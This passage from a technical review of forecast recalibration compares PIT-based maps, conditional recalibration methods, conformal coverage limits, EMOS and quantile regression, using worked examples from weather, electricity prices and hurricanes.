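Zelikman and colleagues also reported that the 2018 method made forecasts wider than their own method did in 44 of 48 model-dataset combinations. On a forest-fire dataset, the dropout network's forecasts had an average width of 9.6 when recalibrated with the 2018 method, compared with 1.9 with theirs. Their method collects the standardised errors, (y − μ)/σ, on held-out data and uses their empirical distribution as the shape of every forecast. For normal forecasts, the PIT value is Φ of the standardised error, so the empirical recalibration map gives the same corrected distribution. The differences in width therefore probably come from how they computed the 2018 map. They mention that it needs an invertible curve, which overconfident models often don't produce.

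### Errors that cancel

In the random-width example, some forecasts are too wide and others too narrow, but the errors balance in the pooled PIT values. Errors in location can balance in the same way. Hamill showed meteorologists in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) that unreliable forecasts can produce a flat rank histogram. A rank histogram shows where each outcome ranks among a set of simulated ones, much as a PIT histogram shows where each outcome falls within a full predictive distribution.

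In the version that Gneiting and colleagues simulated, the true standard deviation is 1. Hamill's forecaster makes one of three errors, each a third of the time: a mean half a degree too high, a mean half a degree too low, or a standard deviation of 1.3. The outcome falls below the stated 5% quantile 12.6% of the time when the mean is too high and 1.6% of the time with each of the other errors, which averages to 5.3%. At every level, the pooled PIT distribution is within 0.32 percentage points of uniform, so the exact recalibration map barely changes the forecasts. But the three errors worsen the log score by an average of 0.10 nats per forecast.

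For the unfocused forecaster, who mixes the true distribution equally with a copy shifted up or down by 1, the errors cancel completely. Write the outcome as a distance from the true mean, μ_t. When the shift is upward, the quantile at level

p = ½(Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1))

is x, and the outcome falls below it with probability Φ(x). When the shift is downward, the quantile at the same level is x − 1, and the probability is Φ(x − 1). The two shifts are equally common, so the average probability is p.

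Point forecasts taken from these distributions are worse too. When the shift is 1, the mean of the unfocused forecast is half a unit too high or too low. Gneiting and Resin show that its mean squared error is then 1.25, compared with 1 for the ideal forecast. The average error is zero, so adding the same constant to every forecast cannot reduce the mean squared error.

### When wider intervals help the CRPS

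For a normal forecast with the right mean, a stated standard deviation s and a true one σ, the formula that Gneiting and colleagues give for the CRPS leads to an expected value of

√(2/π) × √(s² + σ²) − s/√π,

which is lowest when s = σ. The table shows the effect of widening the overconfident forecaster's distributions by different amounts.

| Stated standard deviation (true value 2) | Coverage of 90% interval | Log score (higher is better) | CRPS (lower is better) |
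|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 59% | −2.92 | 1.22 |
| 2 (correct) | 90% | −2.11 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 98.6% | −2.24 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 99.9% | −2.43 | 1.31 |

The right correction improves the CRPS by only 7.5%. Widening the standard deviation to 4 makes the CRPS worse than it was before the correction, although the log score is still better. Small errors in width hardly affect the CRPS. For example, a standard deviation that is 10% too small raises it by about 0.3%. This helps explain why recalibration often improves calibration with little change in the CRPS.

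Unlike the log score, the CRPS can get worse even with the exact recalibration map. Suppose a forecaster predicts the output of a large and a small power plant equally often. The stated standard deviation of 10 megawatts is correct for the large plant, but for the small one the forecaster states 1 megawatt when the truth is 2. The pooled map widens both plants' forecasts. The average log score improves by 0.31 nats, but the average CRPS rises from 3.43 to 3.51 megawatts. The map weights every forecast equally, while the CRPS is in megawatts, so the harm to the large plant's forecasts outweighs the benefit to the small plant's. In Wessel and Allen's tests on German electricity prices, the CRPS also became slightly worse after recalibration.

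A better CRPS can likewise come with worse calibration. The CRPS is twice the average over all quantile levels of the pinball loss, a score for single quantiles that many models minimise in training. *Beyond Pinball Loss* (2020) shows that even when one model has perfect average calibration on a dataset, another can have a lower pinball loss at every level and worse calibration. For example, a model that memorises the data and predicts the actual outcome as every quantile has zero pinball loss, but every outcome is at or below its 5% quantile, rather than 5% of them. The paper also trained a model whose pinball loss on new data kept falling while its calibration got worse. It argues that flexible models put too much weight on sharpness, and that calibration should come first. A user who relies on a model's prediction intervals therefore needs to check their coverage as well as the score.

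### Point forecasts

Widening a distribution evenly on both sides leaves its median unchanged, so the absolute error of the median stays the same. Recalibration moves the median only if the fraction of past outcomes that fell below it differs from one half. Gneiting and Resin prove that adding a constant to a median forecast can reduce its expected absolute error only in that case. Adding a constant to a mean forecast can reduce its expected squared error only if the forecast is biased, and by at most the square of the bias.

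A recalibration map moves each normal forecast by a fixed number of its stated standard deviations, so it moves them all by the same amount only if they have the same width. If the small plant's forecasts were too low and the large plant's were right, the map would raise both and make the large plant's forecasts less accurate.

Widening a skewed distribution also changes its mean. Suppose a rainfall forecast is normal on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.5 when it should be 1. The correction doesn't change the median but raises the mean by 46%. This improves the mean forecast if the map is right, but much of the increase comes from the upper tail, where the archive has the fewest cases.

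## Can the correction depend on the circumstances of each forecast?

A single recalibration map can make forecasts calibrated on average but leave them miscalibrated in every kind of weather. Suppose temperatures vary around their usual value with a standard deviation of 1 degree in calm periods and 3 degrees in storms, and half of all days are stormy. The forecaster always issues the same normal distribution, with the correct mean and a standard deviation of 2 degrees.

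As in the earlier example of volatile and calm days, the exact single map produces the pooled distribution of outcomes. That distribution's 90% interval, ±3.85 degrees, contains 90% of outcomes overall, but nearly all of them in calm periods and only 80% in storms.

A barometer shows which kind of day it is. With that information, the forecaster can sort the archive into calm and stormy days and estimate a map for each:

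Q(u | calm) = Φ(2Φ⁻¹(u))
Q(u | storm) = Φ(⅔Φ⁻¹(u))

The calm map halves the stated standard deviation, and the storm map raises it by half. Both corrected forecasts are then exactly right.

| Forecast | 90% interval, calm | 90% interval, storm | Coverage, calm | Coverage, storm | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ±3.29 | ±3.29 | 99.9% | 73% | −2.24 |
| One map | ±3.85 | ±3.85 | 99.99% | 80% | −2.15 |
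| One map for each kind of day | ±1.64 | ±4.93 | 90% | 90% | −1.97 |

The single map gains 0.08 nats, and the barometer adds another 0.19.

### A map that varies with covariates

Conditional recalibration lets the map depend on covariates x, which are measurements available when the forecaster issues the forecast. The derivation is the same as for a single map, with every probability conditional on x. An outcome is at or below y exactly when its PIT value is at or below P(y | x), so

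F(y | x) = Pr(P(Y | x) ≤ P(y | x) | x) = Q(P(y | x) | x),

where Q(u | x) is the probability, among cases with covariates x, that the PIT value is at or below u.

When the correction depends on x, the average gain in log score is the divergence of the PIT values from uniform at each x, averaged over x. This equals the gain from a single map plus the mutual information between x and the PIT value, which measures how much knowing one helps predict the other. The mutual information is zero only if the PIT values have the same distribution at every x, in which case a single map is enough.

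Estimation error reduces this gain. If estimating a two-parameter map loses about 1/n nats per forecast, estimating two maps loses about 2/n, which is small compared with 0.19 nats once the archive holds a few dozen cases. But a forecaster who sorts 200 cases into 20 groups has only ten PIT values for each map. With a continuous covariate, such as air pressure recorded to several decimal places, hardly any two past cases have the same x, so every method must borrow information from similar cases. The methods differ in which cases they treat as similar and in how much of the map's shape they fix in advance.

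### Conditioning on the forecast itself

Song and colleagues let the map depend on the forecast's own mean and standard deviation, because their aim was auto-calibration. Their maps have the form

Q(u) = σ(a ln u − b ln(1 − u) + c),

where σ is the logistic function. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the map leaves the forecast unchanged. Values of a and b below 1 widen the distribution, values above 1 narrow it, and c shifts it to one side.

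Most forecasts have only one outcome, so Song and colleagues treat a, b and c as smooth functions of the forecast. They estimate these functions with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which similar inputs tend to have similar values. The correction to a forecast of 20 ± 1 therefore depends on the outcomes that followed forecasts such as 20.3 ± 1.1. The exact calculation is intractable, so they approximate it using between 8 and 64 representative forecasts.

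The paper demonstrates the method on 360 simulated points scattered around two straight lines, one flat and one rising. A linear regression runs between the lines and predicts a single hump where there are two. Its PIT values, pooled over all points, are already close to uniform, so a single map barely changed the forecasts. The conditional maps recovered the two humps where the lines are far apart, because a multiplier that is lowest in the middle of a normal forecast splits its hump in two.

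On six real datasets, the method with 32 representative forecasts gave a dropout network a better log score than either no correction or the 2018 method. The comparison with the 2018 method is biased in its favor, because isotonic maps produce jagged densities, which worsen the log score. A single smooth map for all forecasts would have been a fairer baseline. The pinball loss, which jaggedness hardly affects, was lower with the conditional maps on four datasets and slightly higher on two. Results could be unstable on small datasets. For linear regression on 517 forest fires, the negative log score was 1.94 with no correction, 1.81 with 16 representative forecasts and 3.29 with 32.

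Kuleshov and Deshpande dropped the normal forecasts and the fixed shape. They summarise each forecast by nine of its quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, and train a small neural network on held-out cases. The network takes these quantiles and a level τ and estimates the τ-quantile of the outcome. Training minimises the pinball loss over randomly drawn levels. The result replaces the forecast instead of reshaping it, so unlike Q(P), it can give probability to outcomes that had zero probability under the original.

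In effect, this is the regression of outcomes on forecasts that Mincer and Zarnowitz ran in 1969, with a curve in place of the line and a whole distribution in place of the average. It can therefore correct point forecasts too. On a yacht dataset, the 2018 method cut the average absolute error of a Bayesian linear regression only from 6.17 to 5.96, while the method of Song and colleagues cut it to 1.50 and the neural network to 0.90. Gains this large were exceptional, and on the wine data none of the methods made much difference. Kuleshov and Deshpande describe their method as never worse than the alternatives, but in their own results it did worse than the 2018 method for a dropout network on the "cpu" data, with a pinball loss of 31.3 compared with 28.6.

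Neither method can help the forecaster in the opening example, who issues the same distribution every day, because the forecast contains nothing to condition on. After the single map, the forecast is already auto-calibrated, but its coverage in storms is still 80%. If the forecaster had stated a standard deviation of 1.5 on calm days and 2 on stormy ones, the forecasts would have differed between the two kinds of day, and conditioning on them would have corrected the forecasts for both.

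### Regressing PIT values on covariates

Using the barometer requires a map that depends on covariates. Dey, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Conditionally Calibrated Predictive Distributions by Probability-Probability Map*, estimate one with a single regression, a method they call Cal-PIT. It has four steps:

1. Compute the PIT value of each case in a calibration set that the original model has not seen.
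2. For each case, draw several random levels u between 0 and 1, and record a 1 if the PIT value is at or below u and a 0 otherwise.
3. Regress these ones and zeros on x and u together, with a method whose prediction can never fall as u rises, such as a monotonic neural network.
4. Put the new forecast through the fitted function, which is an estimate of Q(u | x).

Step 3 works because the average of a variable that is 1 or 0 is the probability that it is 1, which here is Q(u | x). The fitted function also gives a separate calibration plot for each x, which shows where the original model fails and how.

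Dey and colleagues proved that the corrected forecast approaches the true distribution as fast as the regression approaches Q(u | x), if the true density never exceeds a fixed multiple of the forecast density. An overconfident normal forecast breaks this condition because the ratio of true to forecast density grows without limit in the tails. A second theorem replaces this condition with two others. If the forecast gives some probability to every region where outcomes can occur, and the regression error shrinks to zero uniformly, then the corrected intervals approach the true ones at almost every x. If a forecast leaves out part of the possible range, Dey and colleagues suggest widening it before the correction.

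In their first simulation, the outcome depends on a group membership that the model cannot see, so it splits into two branches over part of the covariate space. They checked the coverage of 90% intervals at each point of a grid, using 1,000 simulated outcomes per point. With 2,000 or more cases in total, half of them for calibration, Cal-PIT had consistently correct coverage across the grid, and the three conformal methods did not. In another simulation, they started from a normal forecast with the wrong shape and gave every method 10,000 cases from the true distribution. Cal-PIT's coverage was again close to 90% at every x, whereas the conformal methods had the right coverage only on average.

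The main application was estimating the distance to galaxies, which astronomers infer from redshift. They can measure redshift precisely for relatively few galaxies and must estimate it from brightness in several colours for the rest. Dey and colleagues started from trainZ, a forecast that gives every galaxy the overall distribution of redshifts. This is a climatological forecast, so its PIT values are almost uniform and a single map would barely change it. They fitted the conditional map to about 44,000 galaxies and evaluated it with a loss based on the squared distance between the forecast and true densities, where lower is better. The loss fell from −0.83 to −10.71, compared with −10.60 for the best of the eleven other methods in the same benchmark.

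The original forecast contained no information specific to individual galaxies, so the regression did all the forecasting. In this extreme case, conditional recalibration is just another way to estimate a conditional distribution. The regression is easier when the starting forecast is good, because Q(u | x) is then close to u everywhere and only a small correction remains to be estimated.

The method also extends to several outcomes at once. *Calibrated Multivariate Regression with Localized PIT Mappings* (2024) estimates the joint distribution of the PIT values of all the outcomes given the covariates and uses it to draw corrected joint forecasts.

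### Rare events and small archives

Dey and colleagues' regression makes no assumption about the shape of the map, so it learns about the tail at x only from past cases that were both similar to x and extreme. Cucuzzella, Izbicki and Lee (2026), in *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps*, calculate how limiting this is. For a reliable estimate, the tail probability must be much larger than

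N^(−2β/(2β+d)),

where N is the number of calibration cases, d the number of covariates and β a measure of how smoothly the map changes with x. If β is 2 and N is 1,000, this is about 1% with two covariates and about 20% with fourteen. These are orders of magnitude, because the formula leaves out constants, but they show how quickly covariates use up an archive.

Their alternative fixes the shape of the map and lets its two parameters vary freely with x:

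Q(u | x) = 1 − (1 − u^a(x))^b(x)

This is the Kumaraswamy family, which resembles the beta distributions that Fackler and King fitted to option prices but has a simpler formula. Every past case near x, including the ordinary ones, now helps to estimate a and b, and the formula extends the result into the tail. More data reduce the estimation error but not the error from choosing the wrong shape. Small errors in a have large effects in the tail, as they do for a beta density.

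Cucuzzella and colleagues first simulated outcomes from a skewed distribution whose location and spread depended on two covariates. The original forecast was a normal distribution with the correct mean and a standard deviation of 1 everywhere. They fitted a and b to the 15 nearest neighbours of each calibration case and regressed these estimates on the covariates. With calibration sets of 25, 50, 75 and 100 cases, the two-parameter map was closer to the true distribution than the free-form one. The advantage was greatest in the smallest sets and in the upper 5% of the distribution.

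Cucuzzella and colleagues then corrected 24-hour forecasts of hurricane wind speed from the US National Hurricane Center. The original forecast was a normal distribution centred on the Center's official forecast, with a standard deviation taken from ten years of its errors. The map depended on 14 measurements, such as humidity, wind shear and current intensity, each taken at three times over the previous 12 hours. They fitted the map to 2,395 sequences from 171 Atlantic storms between 2000 and 2015, and tested it on 1,274 sequences from 95 storms between 2016 and 2022.

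| Measure (knots) | Original forecast | Free-form map | Two-parameter map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error of the mean | 12.11 | 12.96 | 12.05 |
| CRPS | 6.72 | no improvement | 6.65 |
| CRPS, upper tail only | 0.28 | not reported | 0.23 |

The free-form map made the point forecasts 7% worse, which is consistent with having too little data for 42 inputs. The two-parameter map improved the overall CRPS by only 1%, but improved the tail score, which counts only the region above the 95th percentile of errors, by 18%. For storms that strengthened by at least 30 knots within a day, the tail score fell from 0.20 to 0.16. Cucuzzella and colleagues gave no standard errors. Sequences from the same storm overlap, so the effective sample is closer to 95 storms than to 1,274 cases, and a 1% difference in CRPS could be due to chance.

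They also warn that recalibration can make a forecast worse if the calibration data lack an important predictor that the original model used.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every x

All the results so far for individual values of x require either a growing archive or assumptions about the map. Conformal prediction requires neither, but its guarantee is an average over all cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's 95% intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still meet the guarantee, as long as they cover enough more than 95% of outcomes for older patients.

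Ideally, an interval would have 90% coverage at every x, whatever the true distribution. Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman proved that any method with this property must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every x, unless single values of x have positive probability, as "calm" and "storm" do.

Finite data cannot rule out a sudden change at one point. Suppose a method gives a finite interval at a barometer reading of x, and consider a second world that is identical except that temperatures are 100 degrees higher in a tiny range around x. If one day in a million falls in that range, an archive of 1,000 days has less than a 0.1% chance of containing such a day. The two worlds therefore almost always produce the same archive and the same interval, which misses nearly every outcome in that range in the second world. A wider interval would fail in the same way if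 the temperature difference were larger, so no finite interval can guarantee coverage at x.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, such as 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. One crude method achieves this by raising overall coverage. If 99% intervals miss 1% of all cases, and all the misses fall in one group with a tenth of the population, that group's coverage is still 90%. In general, the method needs overall coverage of 1 − αδ, where α is the miss rate allowed within each group. Barber and colleagues proved that no method with this guarantee can do essentially better.

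For the calm and stormy days, δ is one half, so the crude method uses the pooled distribution's 95% interval, ±4.93. That is exactly the right width on stormy days but three times as wide as needed on calm days.

Coverage is still possible for groups that the forecaster names in advance. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) reviews several such relaxations. The simplest applies conformal prediction separately within a fixed number of bins, each of which needs enough cases. Another guarantees coverage for a finite list of groups that may overlap. Lee and Ren's own method computes a miss rate for the neighbourhood of each x and keeps the root mean square of these rates, rather than their average, below the target. A single map fails this test in the calm and storm example, because its miss rates of 0% and 20% average 10% but have a root mean square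 of 14%.

The limit also applies to whole distributions, because a distribution that is right at every x would give such intervals. *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators* (2026) turns random draws from a generative model into a calibrated distribution, and its guarantee therefore covers only the ranks of PIT values. The four methods of conditional recalibration have no such guarantee and rely on assumptions instead.

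| Method | The map varies with | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | The forecast's mean and standard deviation | A three-parameter shape, with parameters that change smoothly between similar forecasts |
| Kuleshov and Deshpande | Nine quantiles of the forecast | A network can learn the distribution of outcomes from these nine numbers |
| Dey and colleagues | Covariates | The forecast gives probability wherever outcomes occur, and the regression converges to the true map |
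| Cucuzzella and colleagues | Covariates | A two-parameter shape that also fits the tail, with parameters that change smoothly with x |

Sudden changes like the one in the second world violate the smoothness assumptions. A forecaster can judge how plausible these assumptions are in a given application, but cannot prove them from the archive.

### Recalibrating within ranges of the outcome

Users sometimes care more about particular outcomes than particular circumstances. Electricity prices, for example, fall below zero when generation exceeds demand, and a plant operator may need reliable forecasts of how far below zero they will fall. Wessel and Allen recalibrate separately within ranges of the outcome, such as prices below zero and several ranges above zero.

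A single map handles this poorly because it works on the PIT scale, where the same price can have different PIT values on different days. A price of zero might be at the forecast's 30% quantile on a windy night and at its 0.1% quantile on an ordinary afternoon. PIT values near zero therefore come mostly from ordinary days with slightly low prices, and they determine the correction for negative prices too.

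Wessel and Allen's method has two parts. The first considers only the cases whose outcome fell in a given range from a to b, and rescales each forecast to that range:

P(y | a to b) = (P(y) − P(a)) / (P(b) − P(a))

Suppose a forecast gave a 2% probability to prices below zero and 0.5% to prices of −20 euros or lower, and the price turned out to be −20 euros. The ordinary PIT value is 0.005, but rescaled to the negative range it is 0.005/0.02, or 0.25. The method fits a separate recalibration map to the rescaled PIT values in each range.

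The second part corrects the probability of each range. It multiplies each range's forecast probability by a constant, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The constants are chosen so that the average corrected probability of each range matches its frequency in the archive. With a constant of 2 for negative prices and 1 for all others, a 4% chance of a negative price would become 7.7%. The corrected pieces then join into one continuous distribution.

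The correction depends on where the outcome falls, which nobody knows in advance, so it is not conditional on circumstances in the way that a correction based on a barometer reading would be. Auto-calibrated forecasts already have the property the correction is meant to produce, so it would do nothing for the forecaster in the opening example, whose forecasts after the single map are auto-calibrated but still cover only 80% of outcomes in storms.

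On the ten benchmark datasets, Wessel and Allen divided the outcomes into five equally frequent ranges and measured the calibration error within each. For a linear regression on the protein data, the average error was 0.445 with no correction, 0.328 after quantile recalibration, 0.005 after Kuleshov and Deshpande's method and 0.0006 after Wessel and Allen's. Their method's overall calibration was slightly worse than that of quantile recalibration, but adding a single map as a last step corrected this. Testing on the same ranges used for fitting favours their method, although it also did well on other ranges.

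The electricity study used hourly day-ahead prices in Germany, with results for 2019 and 2020. The original forecasts came from a neural network that Wessel and Allen retrained every week. The network predicts the four parameters of a flexible distribution that can be skewed. Each correction is based on a rolling 182-day archive, so that the map can follow changes in the network's errors.

| Correction | Calibration error, all prices | Calibration error, negative prices | Forecast ÷ actual number of negative prices | CRPS (euros per MWh) |
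|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0009 | 0.061 | 0.94 | 2.65 |
| Quantile recalibration | 0.0008 | 0.064 | 0.97 | 2.67 |
| Kuleshov and Deshpande | 0.0006 | 0.129 | 1.14 | 2.78 |
| Wessel and Allen | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 1.05 | 2.70 |

All four sets of forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated over all prices, so checking the pooled PIT values would have revealed nothing to correct. Among negative prices, however, the uncorrected forecasts had an error of 0.061, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 8 percentage points between stated and actual frequencies. They exaggerated how far below zero prices would go. Wessel and Allen's method reduced the typical gap to about 2 points, while Kuleshov and Deshpande's raised it to about 12.

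Sparse data probably explain the last result. Prices were negative in 1.9% of hours between 2015 and 2020, and in 3.4% of hours in 2020. Even at the higher rate, a 182-day window contains only about 150 negative prices among 4,368 hours, so fitting them poorly adds little to the average loss that the network minimises. Wessel and Allen's method fits a separate map to those 150 cases, but that map is uncertain too, especially as negative prices tend to come in runs of consecutive hours.

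All three corrections made the CRPS worse, by 0.8% for quantile recalibration, 1.9% for Wessel and Allen's method and 4.9% for Kuleshov and Deshpande's. Wessel and Allen consider a slightly worse CRPS acceptable when the forecasts of important events become reliable. Someone who must plan for negative prices would probably agree, but a trader whose costs depend equally on every hour would do better with the uncorrected forecasts.

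## Can regression build the distribution from point forecasts alone?

Conditional recalibration starts from a predictive distribution, but many forecasters issue only a single number. Past point forecasts and their outcomes show how far off the forecasts tend to be, which is enough to build a distribution.

### Counting past errors

The simplest method assumes that the next error will be like the past ones. If the point forecast for day t was m_t, the error was y_t − m_t, and the distribution around a new forecast m is

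P(y) = share of past errors at or below y − m.

The overconfident forecaster's errors over five days were −2.1, 1.5, 0.1, −1.3 and 2.4 degrees. If tomorrow's forecast is 20 degrees, adding each error to it gives a distribution with probability 0.2 on each of 17.9, 18.7, 20.1, 21.5 and 22.4 degrees. Kuleshov and colleagues suggest applying their Algorithm 1 this way to models that don't produce a distribution, using the error y − m in place of the PIT value.

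The probability of 21 degrees or lower is 0.6, the same value the empirical recalibration map gave after correcting the forecaster's normal distribution. The two methods always agree when the original distribution has the same shape and width every day, because its PIT values then increase with the errors and rank the days in the same order. An existing distribution is therefore worth correcting only if its width or shape changes from case to case in an informative way.

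Counting past errors gives calibrated forecasts if future errors resemble them, but every interval has the same width. In the example of calm and stormy days, the result is the same as with the single map, and the intervals are too narrow in storms.

For temperature a few days ahead, a predictive distribution of constant width loses little accuracy. Walz, Henzi and colleagues (2022), in *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)*, used forecasts from HRES, a single high-resolution run of the European weather centre's model. They fitted a line to past forecasts and outcomes and, in effect, added the line's past errors to each new prediction, which is a form of conformal prediction. This lowered the CRPS three days ahead to 0.731, from 0.998 degrees for the HRES forecast alone, whose CRPS is its mean absolute error because it is a single number. The centre's ensemble, a set of 51 forecasts from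 slightly different starting conditions, scored 0.696, but an ensemble typically needs 10 to 15 times as much computing power as a single run.

### Dividing errors by predicted volatility

If a model predicts the typical size of the error, σ_t, as well as the mean, μ_t, the forecaster can count standardised errors instead, as Zelikman and colleagues did:

ε_t = (y_t − μ_t)/σ_t
P(y) = share of past ε_t at or below (y − μ)/σ

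The intervals now widen and narrow with σ. With the right σ for calm and stormy days, the forecasts are as good as those from a separate map for each kind of day, and the CRPS is 1.13, compared with 1.20 for plain error counting. But if σ_t is unrelated to the real uncertainty, like the random widths in Levi and colleagues' experiment, dividing by it gives worse forecasts than plain counting.

Financial economists often take σ_t from a GARCH model, which predicts each day's variance from the previous day's variance and squared return:

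σ²_t = ω + αy²_{t−1} + βσ²_{t−1}

Diebold and colleagues estimate the coefficients by maximising the log score as if returns were normal, although they know that this is generally false. The false assumption does no harm to the variance estimates in large samples. If the true variance is s² and the model states v, the average loss, apart from a constant, is

½(log v + s²/v).

This is lowest at v = s², whatever the shape of the true distribution. Tim Bollerslev and Jeffrey Wooldridge showed in 1992 that the estimated coefficients approach the true ones as the sample grows if the equations for the mean and variance are right.

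Diebold and colleagues then correct the shape of the resulting normal forecasts with a recalibration map, which is the case that their location-scale condition covers. Engle and González-Rivera took the same first step in 1991, but estimated the density g of the standardised errors directly, so that

f(y) = g((y − μ)/σ)/σ.

The two approaches differ only if the forecaster smooths a density, and then the PIT scale has the advantage in the tails.

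Suppose daily returns have a predicted volatility of 1%, and the shocks follow a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which produces more extreme values than a normal one. The normal forecast puts the loss reached or exceeded once in 100 days at 2.3%, but the true figure is 2.6%. For a loss that happens once in 1,000 days, the normal forecast gives 3.1% and the true figure is 4.6%. When volatility rises to 3%, all of these losses triple, so a bank can use errors from quiet periods to estimate risk in turbulent ones.

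The method also helps with returns over several days. Even if each day's return is normal given the past, the ten-day return is not, because volatility changes along the way. The distribution of the ten-day return also has no known formula. Diebold and colleagues avoid this problem by modelling the ten-day return directly as if it were normal, then correcting the resulting distribution.

### A normal distribution from an ensemble

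An ensemble of weather forecasts provides an estimate of uncertainty, because its members disagree more on some days than on others. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, proposed a regression for both the mean and the variance, known as EMOS. For m forecasts X₁ to X_m with variance S², the predictive distribution is

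N(a + b₁X₁ + … + b_mX_m, c + dS²).

If the members are interchangeable, the weights are equal and the mean becomes a + b × ensemble mean, which is the line that Mincer and Zarnowitz fitted. The variance is a separate linear function of the members' disagreement, with slope d. If that disagreement is unrelated to the size of the error, d is 0 and all the predictive distributions have the same width.

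The two lines can correct errors that a single recalibration map cannot. Suppose calm and stormy days are equally common, and an ensemble has a variance of 1 on calm days and 9 on stormy days but misses a source of error that adds 3 to the variance every day. The true variances are 4 and 12, so c = 3 and d = 1 give the correct variances. A single map multiplies the widths of all normal forecasts by the same factor, so its 90% interval covers 82% of outcomes on calm days and 98% on stormy days.

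Gneiting and colleagues choose the coefficients that give the lowest average CRPS on past cases. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the CRPS has an exact formula, with z = (y − μ)/σ:

CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where φ is the standard normal density. They also tried maximising the log score, but this gave wider intervals. For temperature, the intervals meant to cover 66.7% of outcomes covered 72.7%, compared with 68.6% after fitting by CRPS. The log score penalises the square of the standardised error, so a few large misses can push up the estimated variance.

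They tested the method on two-day-ahead forecasts for the Pacific Northwest in spring 2000, using a five-member ensemble and fitting the method to the 40 most recent days of forecasts. They compared it with the raw ensemble and with a version that corrected each member's bias separately.

| Forecast | Coverage of 66.7% interval | Average width | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure, raw ensemble | 53.9% | 3.93 | 1.61 | −4.84 |
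| Pressure, members corrected | 40.7% | 2.77 | 1.66 | −6.01 |
| Pressure, EMOS | 65.9% | 4.71 | 1.39 | −2.33 |
| Temperature, raw ensemble | 28.7% | 2.55 | 2.07 | −21.45 |
| Temperature, members corrected | 31.1% | 2.44 | 1.89 | −15.50 |
| Temperature, EMOS | 68.6% | 5.43 | 1.61 | −2.49 |

Widths and CRPS are in millibars for pressure and degrees for temperature. Correcting the members one by one made the pressure intervals even narrower, because it pulled the members towards each other. The test covered only 39 days, and nearby stations have similar weather, so it provides far less evidence than the same number of independent observations would.

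EMOS widened the intervals on average, but in 28% of the pressure forecasts its interval was narrower than the ensemble's. At Hope Airport in British Columbia, one day's five forecasts were spread over 13.1 millibars. Over the preceding 40 days, the spread had hardly predicted the size of the error, so the estimated d, the coefficient on the ensemble variance, was 0. The EMOS interval was only 4.6 millibars wide, and it contained the outcome. For most of the pressure test, d was negligible, so much of the gain came from a better mean and a more realistic constant width.

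Recalibration has an advantage over regression on point forecasts when the original distribution has an informative shape. Suppose half of an ensemble's members predict about 10 degrees and half about 20, because a cold front may or may not arrive, and each group has a standard deviation of 1. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives a probability of about 30% to temperatures between 13 and 17, while the ensemble gives them almost none. A recalibration map would keep the two peaks. Rain also needs a family of distributions other than the normal, because many days have exactly zero rain. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) uses a skewed distribution for precipitation and moves all the probability below zero to zero.

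In recent studies, a simple regression achieved much of the possible gain. *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)* (2025) compared wind forecasts at 169 stations. Replacing the raw ensemble with EMOS gave the largest improvement. Adding other weather variables improved the CRPS by about another 5%, and adding averages over the surrounding area improved it by about 5% more. But regression can overcorrect. In *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods* (2025), two versions of EMOS turned a solar power ensemble that was much too narrow into forecasts that were slightly too wide at medium probabilities.

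The same idea works for a model that issues a single forecast. *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records* (2026) fits normal distributions to forecasts from Pangu, an AI weather model. In one version, the mean is a + bx, where x is the current forecast, and the standard deviation is

exp{c + e log(s + 0.05)},

where s is the standard deviation of the current forecast and those made 12 and 24 hours earlier for the same date. If successive forecasts keep changing, s is large, and a positive e makes the distribution wider. The 0.05 keeps the logarithm finite when the forecasts are identical.

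### Quantile regression on forecasts

Economic forecasts often come from surveys that report a single consensus number, and the forecast errors need not be symmetric. Gaglianone and Lima (2012), in *Constructing Density Forecasts from Quantile Regressions*, estimate the distribution without assuming its shape and apply their method to the Survey of Professional Forecasters' predictions of US unemployment.

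Gaglianone and Marins (2016), in *Evaluation of Exchange Rate Point and Density Forecasts*, set out the formulas. With a single forecast x, the model is

y = α₀ + α₁x + (γ₀ + γ₁x)η,

where η is a shock with an unknown distribution G that does not depend on x. The spread γ₀ + γ₁x must be positive. Because the shock enters in proportion to the spread, each quantile of y is a straight line in x:

quantile at level τ = β₀(τ) + β₁(τ)x,
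β₀(τ) = α₀ + γ₀G⁻¹(τ), β₁(τ) = α₁ + γ₁G⁻¹(τ).

The forecaster fits a separate line for each τ by minimising the pinball loss. For a stated quantile v and an outcome y, the loss is τ(y − v) if y is above v and (1 − τ)(v − y) if it is below. At τ = 0.95, an outcome one point above the line adds 0.95 to the loss and an outcome one point below adds only 0.05, so the line that minimises the loss has about 95% of outcomes at or below it.

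Suppose unemployment forecasts are right on average and have normal errors with a standard deviation of a tenth of the forecast. The 5% line is then 0.84x and the 95% line is 1.16x. If half the forecasts are 4% and half are 10%, the two methods give these 90% intervals:

| Forecast | Counting errors | Coverage | Quantile regression | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | ±1.29 | 99.9% | ±0.66 | 90% |
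| 10% | ±1.29 | 80% | ±1.64 | 90% |

The CRPS falls from 0.412 to 0.395 percentage points, or by about 4%. This calculation uses the exact regression lines, and estimated lines would reduce the CRPS by less.

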